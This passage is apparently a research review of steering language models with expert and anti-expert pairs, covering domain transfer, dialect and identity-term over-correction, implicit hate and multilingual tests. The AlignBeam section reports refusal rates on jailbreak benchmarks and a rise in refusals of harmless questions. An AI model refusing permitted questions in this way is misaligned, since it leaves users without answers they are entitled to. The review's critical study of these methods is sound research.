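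Liu and colleagues applied the same GPT-2 reference models to Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, through an interface that revealed only the 100 most likely tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, so the reference models did not have to be fine-tuned from the model they steered. They also trained an expert and an anti-expert on only 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments. Training took about three minutes, and steering with these models reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. More data helped further, but a clinic would not need a million labelled notes to start.

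These results date from 2021 and cover only short continuations. The domains are also not very far apart. Online comments and web pages are both general English, often about the same news and people, and insults look similar in both. The experiment shows that an offset can still work when the source of the text changes, but it doesn't test a larger shift, such as one to clinical notes, which also differ from comments in vocabulary, grammar and purpose.

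### From film reviews to web text

The sentiment experiment involves a bigger change of subject. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on about 5,000 positive film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and another on about 4,700 negative ones. They then used these models to steer GPT-2 as it continued sentence openings from the web, most of which were not about films.

They sorted the prompts by how GPT-2 continued them without steering. Neutral prompts led to 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, and negative prompts led to none. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were positive with steering towards positive sentiment.

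| System | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02 | 0.00 | 29.28 |
| CTRL | 61.81 | 18.88 | 43.79 |
| Anti-expert only | 60.72 | 4.43 | 46.00 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 79.83 | 43.80 | 64.32 |
| Matched pair, large models | 94.46 | 36.42 | 45.83 |

On neutral prompts, the expert and anti-expert together did far better than the expert alone, with much lower perplexity. Subtracting the anti-expert removed most of the expert's drift towards films and left a preference for positive wording that also worked on other subjects. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence for training the two models on matched corpora, because text about films is so easy to recognise as unwanted.

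CTRL, a language model that writes according to a label at the start of its input, shows the opposite failure. Its labelled examples of sentiment came from Amazon reviews, and Liu and colleagues concluded that its control was largely limited to reviews. On other prompts its text was fairly fluent, but the requested sentiment had little effect.

Negative prompts were much harder. The pair turned only 36.42 per cent of continuations positive, compared with 43.80 per cent for the expert alone. This may be because nearly all of the base model's likely continuations of these prompts are negative, and the offset can only reorder the ones left after truncation. The expert alone isn't limited to those continuations, so it can move to a different topic.

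Steering from positive to negative was easier. On prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continued positively, the expert and anti-expert made 64 per cent of continuations negative. Liu and colleagues suggest that a positive opening is easier to turn negative than the reverse.

All these percentages are less reliable because the sentiment classifier was trained on the same film reviews as the reference models. If steering added the vocabulary of favourable reviews, the classifier could easily label a sentence positive even when a general reader would not. This makes the expert's lead on negative prompts especially doubtful, since the expert often wrote about films.

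Crowd workers preferred the expert and anti-expert pair to GPT-2, CTRL, GeDi and two other methods for making negative prompts positive, and found its text more fluent and more relevant to the prompt. They did not compare the pair with the expert alone. Steering does carry over from film reviews to web text, but the size of the effect, as measured by a neutral judge, is unknown.

### A larger base model is not a new domain

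In their proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 70B with the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B. On average, this closed 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned 70B model and Meta's chat version. This main result is often read as evidence of broad transfer.

Results varied widely around the average. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, the steered model outscored the official chat model, 85.1 to 79.6. On maths word problems, steering raised the score from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, closing only about half the gap to direct tuning, which reached 51.8 per cent.

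This experiment varied the size of the base model. The small chat model had learned to answer questions and decline harmful requests, and the tests used the same kinds of prompts. The results are strong evidence that a correction learned at 7 billion parameters still works at 70 billion, but they don't show whether it works on text unlike the small pair's tuning data.

The code experiments further separate the two issues. The expert was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had trained further on code, especially Python, and the anti-expert was the ordinary 7B model. Scores on two programming benchmarks, CodexEval and DS-1000, measure how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

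| Base model and benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | 7B code expert alone | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, CodexEval | 33.7 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 78.6 |
| 13B, DS-1000 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B, CodexEval | 62.0 | 70.7 | 68.9 | 89.2 |
| 70B, DS-1000 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 53.6 | 67.6 |

Steering nearly doubled the 13B model's score on CodexEval, yet the result was still worse than running the small expert by itself. Only the 70B model on CodexEval beat the expert, and by less than two points. Rearranging the formula helps to explain this:

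$$s_{\text{7B, code}} + \big(s_{\text{13B, base}} - s_{\text{7B, base}}\big)$$

The steered model can be read as the code expert plus the difference between a larger general model and a smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model's extra general training helps little once a model has specialised. It did help in the chat experiments, because a larger model contains more factual knowledge.

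In this case the reference models were well suited to the deployment text but the base model was not, and a good offset did not make up for that. Anyone considering proxy-tuning for a specialist domain should run the small expert alone as a baseline, since it may perform better and use less compute.

In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter expert on recent news articles and used it to steer OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data stopped in September 2021, on multiple-choice questions about later events. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. The researchers had found the articles by searching for the test questions themselves, so these covered the questions about as well as they could. An expert trained on general news might have added less.

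### Other model families

More recent work has tried offsets on base models from a different family than the reference models. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, one tuned to follow instructions (the expert) and one not, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems from 55.3 to 76.6 per cent. The expert alone scored 51.9. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering raised Llama's score from 27.8 to 59.5 per cent, while the expert scored 35.2. On a test of open-ended instructions, the steered model only equalled the expert, at 33.5. Steering produced large gains even though the models differed in family and tokeniser, but the tasks are again ones that developers routinely tune instruction models for.

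Zhang and colleagues found something similar for long reasoning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was much worse than Qwen2.5-32B at science questions and programming, but steering with it raised the larger model's score from 36.9 to 41.8 per cent on science and from 48.3 to 54.1 per cent on programming. An expert can evidently steer usefully in areas where its own answers are poor. The same small pair also improved three models from other families, by as much as 25.9 points, though the researchers tested those models only on maths.

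Their further training of the small model tests the effect of domain more directly. It used 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions, all about maths. Steering with the retrained model improved maths performance by 3.7 per cent in relative terms compared with steering with the original small model, but lowered the programming score from 54.1 to 52.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training depends on the domain and needs examples from several domains. A drop of 1.7 points on 200 problems is small, and the steered model still did better than the unsteered one. The extra training seems not to have carried over to code, but also to have done little damage there.

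Wu and colleagues report a clear failure across model families, though they used the expert and anti-expert in training rather than decoding. The maths-trained Qwen3 pair that raised a Qwen3 model's score by 26.8 points lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.7 points and, in a separate test, lowered its code score by 6.4 points. Changing the anti-expert to Qwen2.5-3B turned the maths result into a gain of 6.7 points. The distance between the base model's predictions and the anti-expert's did not predict success, so a deployer cannot screen pairs by that measure alone.

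It is unclear why this pair failed when Zhang and colleagues successfully steered three other model families. Training and decoding may behave differently. The starting models were also quite different. Qwen2.5-7B solved under 2 per cent of the competition problems before training, whereas the models in the successful cases had already been instruction-tuned. For now, success with one base model is weak evidence that steering will work with another.

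### Specialist models

The work closest to the clinic's situation is by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who studied models that companies and researchers had fine-tuned for medicine, finance or maths and that had little resistance to harmful requests. Their method, AlignBeam, mixes the specialist's next-token probabilities with those of a small, general safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and uses no anti-expert. It generates three candidate answers at once and mixes the probabilities only for the opening of each, usually the first six tokens. The specialist finishes all three alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

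The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused before and after steering. The requests in AdvBench are direct, those in HarmBench-Contextual are framed in a particular setting, and those in WildJailbreak are disguised over several sentences.

| Specialist | AdvBench | HarmBench-Contextual | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 40.2 → 91.7 | 9.7 → 69.4 | 14.1 → 16.2 |
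| Finance | 29.6 → 94.8 | 30.6 → 80.6 | 42.7 → 33.2 |
| Maths | 11.2 → 80.6 | 9.7 → 61.3 | 11.5 → 15.0 |

General safety training carried over to specialist models from another model family. It also worked on medical text, which matters more for clinical use. On 900 harmful medical requests, many in clinical or academic language, the share of the medical model's answers that a separate classifier rated safe rose from 77.3 to 96.8 per cent.

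WildJailbreak is the exception, with only small gains. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the short period of mixing, since a disguised request may produce harmful text only after the first few tokens. The finance model refused less often after steering. Chawla and colleagues count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot", and they argue that the steered model declined in other words. But the finance model's score from the benchmark's own judge also fell slightly, from 43.2 to 41.4 per cent.

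AlignBeam also has a drawback that a matched pair is meant to reduce. It has no anti-expert to subtract, so everything about the safety-trained model enters the mixture, including its tendency to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. On one set of such questions, AlignBeam raised a general Llama model's refusal rate from 11.0 to 22.3 per cent, and changing the mixing weight made little difference.

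Chawla and colleagues compared AlignBeam with ordinary proxy-tuning, but only on Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model. On AdvBench, where 95.6 per cent of the model's responses were already safe, proxy-tuning raised that share by 2.5 points and AlignBeam raised it by 3.8. On HarmBench-Contextual, proxy-tuning gained 4.9 points and AlignBeam 25.8, and on WildJailbreak they gained 1.8 and 5.0. HarmBench-Contextual has only 62 prompts, so proxy-tuning's gain there amounts to about three answers. The medical and finance results therefore support borrowing safety from a general model, but they do not test subtracting an anti-expert on specialist text.

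## Over-correction of dialect and identity terms

Steering can also damage text that needed no correction. A patient might describe a symptom to the clinic's system in African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. If the reference models have learned to associate AAE with toxicity from the comments they were trained on, the offset will push the system away from the patient's dialect, and perhaps from the subject too.

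*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) looks for this kind of harm in GPT-2 medium after detoxifying it in four ways. Only one of these, GeDi, uses a reference model (here a fine-tuned GPT-2 small). Domain-adaptive pretraining trains the base model itself further on non-toxic comments. Plug and play language models (PPLM) train a toxicity classifier on the base model's internal activations and adjust those activations during generation to lower the toxicity score. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

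All four methods were trained on Civil Comments, the Jigsaw dataset that Liu and colleagues also used for DExperts. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10 to 50 per cent of annotators had marked as toxic.

### Perplexity on harmless tweets

Xu and colleagues first measured the detoxified models' perplexity on tweets that people had written. This measures how well the steered model predicts the tweets, not how fluent its output is. For dialect, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in White-aligned English (WAE), their term for English associated with white speakers. For identity, they collected 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They used the Perspective API to separate harmless tweets from toxic ones.

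Detoxification raised perplexity on harmless WAE tweets, and more so on AAE tweets and tweets with identity mentions. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless WAE tweets and 4.3-fold on the identity tweets. The identity tweets had no matched counterparts, so other differences in subject or wording may account for some of that gap.

Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength, ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. Strong steering therefore reduced the typical probability of the correct next token by a factor about 130 times larger on AAE than on WAE.

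The ratio of 400 shows that the bias grows with steering strength, but it does not measure how much worse the system's writing became. GeDi raises a class probability to the power ω. At the default ω of 30, this favours a token with a 90 per cent chance of being harmless over one with a 50 per cent chance by a factor of about 45 million. Perplexity was nearly infinite at that setting, so Xu and colleagues used ω = 0.3 when comparing GeDi with the other methods. Human judgements are a better guide to the bias's practical effect.

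### What human readers found

For these judgements, Xu and colleagues prompted the models with the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets and generated 30 more tokens. For each example, three crowd workers saw a continuation from ordinary GPT-2 beside one from a detoxified model and chose the better one on toxicity, topic, fluency and style.

All four methods produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but its quality was usually lower. More than 80 per cent of annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than GPT-2's, and every method except domain-adaptive pretraining scored worse than GPT-2 on fluency.

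Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style, with the largest drop in topic. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject after an AAE prompt, and annotators preferred GeDi on topic only half as often as after a WAE prompt. When given an AAE tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi produced a continuation that began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

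The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect. But the readers' judgements agree in direction with the perplexity results, and they are based on text that a user would see.

### How far the result carries over to DExperts

Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, and the main experiments by Liu and colleagues do not compare dialects. But both methods compare a prediction of harmless comments with a prediction of toxic ones, so if the labels in Civil Comments link a dialect word with toxicity, both should penalise that word.

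The size of the effect is harder to carry over. Let Δ(v) be the offset for token $v$, and let $S$ be the evidence from the text so far, positive if it looks harmless and negative if it looks toxic. Leaving out the adjustment for length and assuming that both classes are equally common, the formula given by Krause and colleagues multiplies the token's weight by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S+\Delta(v))}}\right)^{\omega}$$

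Suppose a dialect word has an offset of −1, its standard equivalent has an offset of 0, and ω = 2. If $S$ is −4, GeDi cuts the odds of the dialect word by a factor of about 7.2. If $S$ is 4, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.06. DExperts does not use $S$, so at α = 2 it cuts them by a factor of about 7.4 in both cases.

GeDi therefore steers hardest when the earlier text looks toxic. If it misclassifies AAE as toxic, it will steer strongly throughout an AAE message and barely at all through the same message in WAE, which widens the gap between them. DExperts would probably show a smaller ratio, though this does not mean it would do less harm to the AAE message. In Liu and colleagues' tests on web prompts, it also reduced fluency much less than GeDi did.

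So I expect a pair of DExperts models trained on these comments to penalise AAE, but I wouldn't use 400 or any other figure from the GeDi experiment to predict by how much.

### Unfamiliar text or biased labels

Two explanations fit these results. AAE may be rare in the reference corpus, so the reference models predict it badly and their errors don't cancel. Alternatively, the corpus may wrongly associate AAE with toxicity, and the models have accurately learned that association.

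There is good evidence that such associations exist. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive. When annotators knew a tweet's probable dialect, they marked it offensive significantly less often, so at least part of the problem lay in the labelling. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five.

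In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study by Sap's group, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The annotators' race made no difference to these ratings, so recruiting a more diverse group may not be enough to fix the labels.

Sampling bias is a further problem for identity terms, and it can arise even if every label is correct. Abusive comments often attack particular groups, so the names of those groups are overrepresented in the toxic corpus. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, give "gay" and "muslim" as examples of words that toxicity models wrongly associate with toxicity. An anti-expert trained on such comments will give "gay" a high probability, and the offset will then lower the word's probability even in a harmless sentence.

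More data of the same kind helps with unfamiliarity, because each model's estimates become less noisy. It doesn't remove label bias. Take corpora of about the size Liu and colleagues used, 1.4 million harmless comments and 160,000 toxic ones, and suppose that 1 per cent of each is in AAE. Now suppose annotators wrongly mark a tenth of the harmless AAE comments as toxic:

| | AAE comments, correct labels | AAE comments, biased labels | AAE share, biased labels |
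|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic corpus | 14,000 | 12,600 | 0.9% |
| Toxic corpus | 1,600 | 3,000 | 1.9% |

Because the toxic corpus is so much smaller, a modest rate of mislabelling nearly doubles its share of AAE. For a word that occurs only in AAE, the expert-to-anti-expert ratio falls to about 0.48, and at α = 2 steering cuts the word's weight to less than a quarter. Ten times as many comments would make the estimate of this ratio more precise but would not change the ratio itself. More data would also not correct sampling bias unless the new comments included more harmless mentions of the groups concerned.

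This calculation applies best to the first dialect word in a message. Once a message is clearly in AAE, both models should predict more AAE, and the ratio should move back towards 1. But the penalty will persist if annotators were more likely to mark a comment as toxic the more dialect features it had, because each further feature then counts against the text.

### What the existing evidence can separate

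Xu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise in perplexity probably comes from the shift from comments to tweets. That shift can explain why the models got worse on harmless WAE, but not by itself why they worsened more on AAE, because both texts in each pair are tweets with the same meaning. However, the pairing doesn't rule out the possibility that AAE tweets differ more from the comments than WAE tweets do.

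They attribute the bias to the labels, which is plausible, but none of their experiments changed the labels. The bias grows with steering strength, but this doesn't favour their explanation, since stronger steering magnifies both kinds of error.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence that unfamiliarity is not the only cause of over-correction. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then trained further versions after using the Perspective API to remove documents above a toxicity threshold. The strictest threshold left only 22 per cent of the documents. They also tested PPLM and output filtering, but no method with a reference model.

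Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses (log perplexity) of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among sentences about the ethnic groups tested, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Because the loss rose most on the text the language model had predicted best, the classifier's associations are a more likely cause than the model's unfamiliarity with the text. However, the classifier's training comments may have contained few harmless mentions of Hispanic Americans.

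For dialect, the results fit both explanations. AAE made up 0.07 per cent of the documents in the web corpus. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets than on WAE tweets (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened this gap.

Work on toxicity classifiers comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used an automatic, dialect-aware method to correct the labels of existing training data. This weakened the association between AAE and toxicity, and worked better than trying to remove the bias from a model trained on the original labels. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signs of AAE, which substantially reduced its false positives on that dialect. Neither improvement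 depended on collecting more AAE text.

An experiment on steering could separate the causes by training four pairs of reference models:

| | Original labels | Labels from annotators who know the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
| Original comments plus more AAE | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |

The researchers would then compare offsets for dialect words and their standard equivalents in harmless messages. If pair 3 penalises AAE much less than pair 1, unfamiliarity was an important cause. If pair 2 penalises it much less than pair 1, the labels were an important cause. They should also train each pair several times with different random seeds, because errors from unfamiliarity should vary between runs, whereas biased labels should penalise dialect words every time. For identity terms, they would need to add harmless mentions of each group instead of relabelling, since the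 original labels may be correct.

### Why standard scores can hide the damage

The same associations affect the tools researchers use to measure success. Welbl and colleagues prompted their models with tweets in each dialect and compared scores from the Perspective API with human ratings. In the table, the Perspective API figure is toxicity probability, as in the DExperts results, and the human figure is an average rating from 0 to 1.

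| Model and judge | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, classifier | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Strictest filtering, classifier | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered, people | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filtering, people | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The classifier scores text generated from African American English (AAE) prompts as more toxic, both before and after filtering. People rated 100 samples in each condition and found no clear difference. A developer who relied on the classifier might respond to the higher AAE scores by steering harder, making the over-correction worse.

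False positives also become more prominent as real toxicity falls. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 per cent of the unfiltered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2 per cent of such outputs after the strictest filtering. One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations and judged about a third false positives, a third unclear and a third toxic.

Perplexity can also miss bias. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of outputs, it can't raise the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by more than $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ per token. Suppose a filter rejects 999 out of 1,000 texts that mention women. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.07 per token, or about 7 per cent in perplexity, even though the system has almost stopped writing about women. A small gap in perplexity between groups therefore doesn't prove that a system is fair, though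 a large gap is a sign of bias.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an expert and anti-expert pair directly on dialect or identity terms. *UniDetox* (2025) ran DExperts on newer models of about 7 billion parameters and found that the results varied from model to model, but this was a test of detoxification in general.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 reward models on matched texts in AAE and mainstream English. When software had translated the texts into AAE, the models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the better of two responses. They also generally scored AAE responses lower, even when the prompt was in AAE.

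Some of the 17 models were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and for these Mire and colleagues used the implicit reward described earlier, a log-ratio much like an offset. The three models with DPO in their names all favoured mainstream English on the machine-translated texts, by 0.48 to 0.62 standard deviations, but favoured AAE on pairs written by people, by 0.14 to 0.49. The human-written texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they were unlike the models' training data. These models had also learned general preferences about responses, not toxicity. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that every log-ratio penalises AAE, and not to test one only on machine-translated dialect.

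The underlying gap persists in larger base models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models of 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that, even after text in AAE, all six assigned lower perplexity to a continuation in standard English. Before any intervention, perplexity on AAE was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high as on standard English. Adding a "dialect direction" to the models' activations lowered perplexity on AAE by 3.5 to 13.3 per cent, so steering can also reduce dialect bias if developers design it to.

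Identity terms also still trigger moderation systems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three recent safety classifiers on sentences from the web. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, flagged 38.1 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5 per cent of those about cisgender people, and the other two showed similar gaps. The sentences were not matched for content, so some of the difference may reflect what the pages were about. But a developer who used such a classifier to sort text into expert and anti-expert corpora would risk building the same association into the offset.

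## Under-correction of harms and languages missing from the training text

The offset that penalises a harmless dialect word can also fail to penalise a harmful sentence. Suppose a clinician writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain instead of "reports" being in pain. "Claims" casts doubt on the patient, but it is common in both abusive and harmless comments, so steering hardly changes its probability.

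Steering under-corrects polite stereotypes for the same reason. In an invented example, the anti-expert gives a slur ten times the probability that the expert does, so steering at α = 1.5 removes about 97 per cent of the slur's weight. A stereotype in the same example has twelve ordinary words, none of which the offset could remove, because each is only 3 per cent less probable under the expert than under the anti-expert. Steering multiplies their combined weight by 0.97 to the power 18, or about 0.58, so the sentence stays more than half as likely as before.

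The labels add to the problem. Liu and colleagues left out comments that only a minority of annotators objected to, and these probably included many polite stereotypes. Any stereotype that no annotator objected to went into the expert's training text, so the offset may even favour it slightly.

### A test on implicit hate

Implicit hate is hostility towards a group expressed without slurs, threats or swearing. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate examples of it. They showed the model short lists of sentences about one of 13 minority groups and had it add a similar sentence. One result described Black people as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment". The resulting collection has 274,186 statements, and 98.2 per cent of them contain no profanity or slurs. About half came from hostile examples and the rest from benign ones, so that classifiers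 trained on the collection would not learn to treat every mention of a minority as hateful.

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (May 2026) tested DExperts on ToxiGen in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They steered GPT-2 Small with the original reference models from 2021 and generated one continuation per prompt. They had lowered α from 2.0 to 1.5 because the stronger setting produced repetitive text. They scored the continuations with the Perspective API and counted any score below 0.5 as safe.

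| Prompts | Steering | New tokens allowed | Safe continuations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | None | 20 | 95.8% | 0.2 s |
| RealToxicityPrompts | α = 1.5 | 20 | 100% | 2.0 s |
| ToxiGen | α = 1.5 | 30 | 98.5% | 3.2 s |

Surana and colleagues conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. That may well be true, given how the offset works, but their experiment doesn't show it.

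### What the 1.5-point gap can support

The main problem is that the table has no row for ToxiGen without steering. If unsteered GPT-2 produces toxic continuations of these prompts 15 per cent of the time, steering removed nine-tenths of them, but if it does so only 1.5 per cent of the time, steering made no difference. The 100 and 98.5 per cent figures also come from different sets of prompts, and one set may be harder than the other.

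Surana and colleagues also give no sample sizes. If each test had 200 continuations, the gap would be three failures against none, and three failures split at random between the tests would all fall in the same test a quarter of the time. If each had 1,000, the gap would be 15 against none, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts may reflect a small sample. When Liu and colleagues used small reference models, 11.8 per cent of prompts yielded at least one toxic continuation in 25, which implies that at least 0.5 per cent of all continuations were toxic. At that rate, 600 continuations would have only a 5 per cent chance of including no toxic ones. The base models and settings differ, though, so this is only weak evidence.

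The ToxiGen prompts also differed from Surana and colleagues' description. The dataset's "prompt" field holds the list of example sentences that Hartvigsen and colleagues gave to GPT-3, but Surana and colleagues treat it as the opening of a statement. They also call all 274,000 statements toxic, although many of the lists are benign, including one of remarks about Native American history and culture. It is therefore unclear how many of the test prompts invited hateful text.

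Surana and colleagues also list a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words, for the steered runs but not for the unsteered one. So even the rise from 95.8 to 100 per cent may not be due to the offset alone.

Longer outputs and longer prompts are a simpler explanation for the extra time than the paper's suggestion that DExperts works harder on difficult prompts to find a safe continuation. DExperts runs three models once for each token, whatever the text is about, and doesn't search for a continuation. If 20 tokens take 2.0 seconds, 30 should take 3.0, which leaves 0.2 seconds to explain, and the ToxiGen prompts were long lists that take more time to process. The tenfold slowdown from steering is also larger than the method requires, since three models of equal size should need about three times the computing of one.

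With these settings, steered GPT-2 Small crossed Perspective's toxicity threshold on some ToxiGen prompts. This shows only that a perfect score on web prompts does not guarantee one elsewhere. The gap between the two scores can't measure how much weaker steering is against implicit hate.

### ToxiGen with an unsteered baseline

*UniDetox* comes closer to a proper test, because it ran the same ToxiGen prompts with and without the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. The anti-experts were trained on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The test covered those subjects plus physical and mental disability, which the training examples left out. The figures below are toxicity probabilities based on Perspective scores.

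| Base model | Steering strength | Subjects in the training text | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 1.8 | 0.68 → 0.44 | 0.67 → 0.41 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 0.44 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.27 → 0.14 |

Steering reduced toxicity on every model, and the relative reduction was at least as large for disability as for the subjects in the anti-experts' training text. This is good evidence that a correction can work for a group missing from its training text. GPT-2 XL gained little because it was hardly steered. The researchers chose each steering strength to keep perplexity within a limit, and at a strength of 1.8 this model's perplexity rose to 69, compared with 26 for OPT-6.7B. Falcon's gain was large, but its perplexity also rose, from 10.7 to 28.7.

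However, these results don't show that an anti-expert trained on overt insults can correct for hostility expressed without profanity or slurs. *UniDetox* took its hate speech from a collection in which 83.3 per cent of the entries contain neither, by Hartvigsen and colleagues' count. Its anti-experts had therefore seen many examples of such hostility, which the Jigsaw comments may not provide. To test the difference directly, researchers could train one anti-expert on each kind of text and run both on the same prompts.

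### The judge misses implicit hate too

Both experiments rely on automatic judges, which are weakest on the harm in question. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. All five let through too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ+ people, though OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that Perspective gave implicitly ableist comments much lower toxicity scores than disabled readers did.

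Measurement error is a bigger problem than usual for DExperts because its training comments and Perspective, which judges its outputs, both come from Jigsaw. A stereotype that the offset fails to suppress has a good chance of getting past Perspective too, so the true failure rate on ToxiGen could be well above the measured 1.5 per cent.

The true failure rate could also be lower, since classifiers tend to flag harmless mentions of minorities and ToxiGen's prompts are full of such mentions. Some of the replication's failures may have been harmless sentences about Muslims or gay people. Surana and colleagues read failed cases and describe stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and backhanded compliments, but they give no counts. Reading only the flagged cases also can't reveal what Perspective missed.

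They could have reduced the false alarms by relying on Perspective's "identity attack" score, which they collected but did not make their main measure. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared this score with Perspective's general toxicity score on test sentences about various groups and found that "identity attack" identified hate speech more accurately for every group. The general toxicity score was high for harmless swearing and reclaimed slurs.

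*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective several times without clear notice. In one case, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Safety rates from 2021 and 2026 may therefore differ even if the steered text is identical.

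### Slang, specialist fields and long conversations

There appears to be no published test of a matched expert and anti-expert on new slang, and the mechanism gives little reason to expect good results. The replication used the 2021 reference models unchanged. A coded insult that emerged after that would either be missing from both models' training text or appear there only in its innocent sense. In the first case the offset is close to noise, and in the second it may be close to zero.

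AlignBeam is still the closest evidence for specialist fields. It increased refusals in medical and financial models, but it has no anti-expert. Clinical language that demeans patients would be a harder test than the harmful requests used with AlignBeam, because the offending words are often part of a doctor's normal vocabulary.

The toxicity tests described here also leave out long conversations. They stop after 20 or 30 new tokens, while a hostile implication can build up over several replies, none of which would stand out alone. Perspective would be poorly suited to scoring such conversations because it scores only the first 501 characters of its input. Surana and colleagues mention a newer set of 2,546 prompts, filtered from over a million real conversations with 25 language models. These prompts drew out more toxicity than ToxiGen prompts that were about equally toxic. Surana and colleagues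 did not run DExperts on the newer set.

### Training the reference models in several languages

A patient who writes in Spanish presents a different problem if the reference models were trained only on English comments, because that data doesn't directly show which Spanish words are abusive. Any useful correction has to come from what the models already represent in common across the two languages.

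In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts on mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on 61 languages. They fine-tuned an expert and an anti-expert on comments from several languages at once and steered at α = 2. For prompts, they translated 600 English template sentences about different kinds of people, such as "I'm currently an upper-class man".

For each prompt they took the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations, then averaged these scores over all prompts. They report the percentage fall in this average relative to the unsteered model in the same language, because Perspective's scores are not comparable between languages. When they translated 50 hateful English sentences into Portuguese, for example, 34 scored higher in Portuguese.

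| Training comments | Languages tested | Fall in maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Written in each language | Six high-resource | 28% |
| Translated from English | Six high-resource | 32% |
| Same comments translated into every language | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 12% |
| Different comments translated into each language | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 43% |

The six high-resource languages, for which a lot of training text exists, were English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. On comments written in these languages, the reduction ranged from 16 per cent in Portuguese to 44 per cent in Russian. An average would hide this variation, so a deployer needs the figure for each language.

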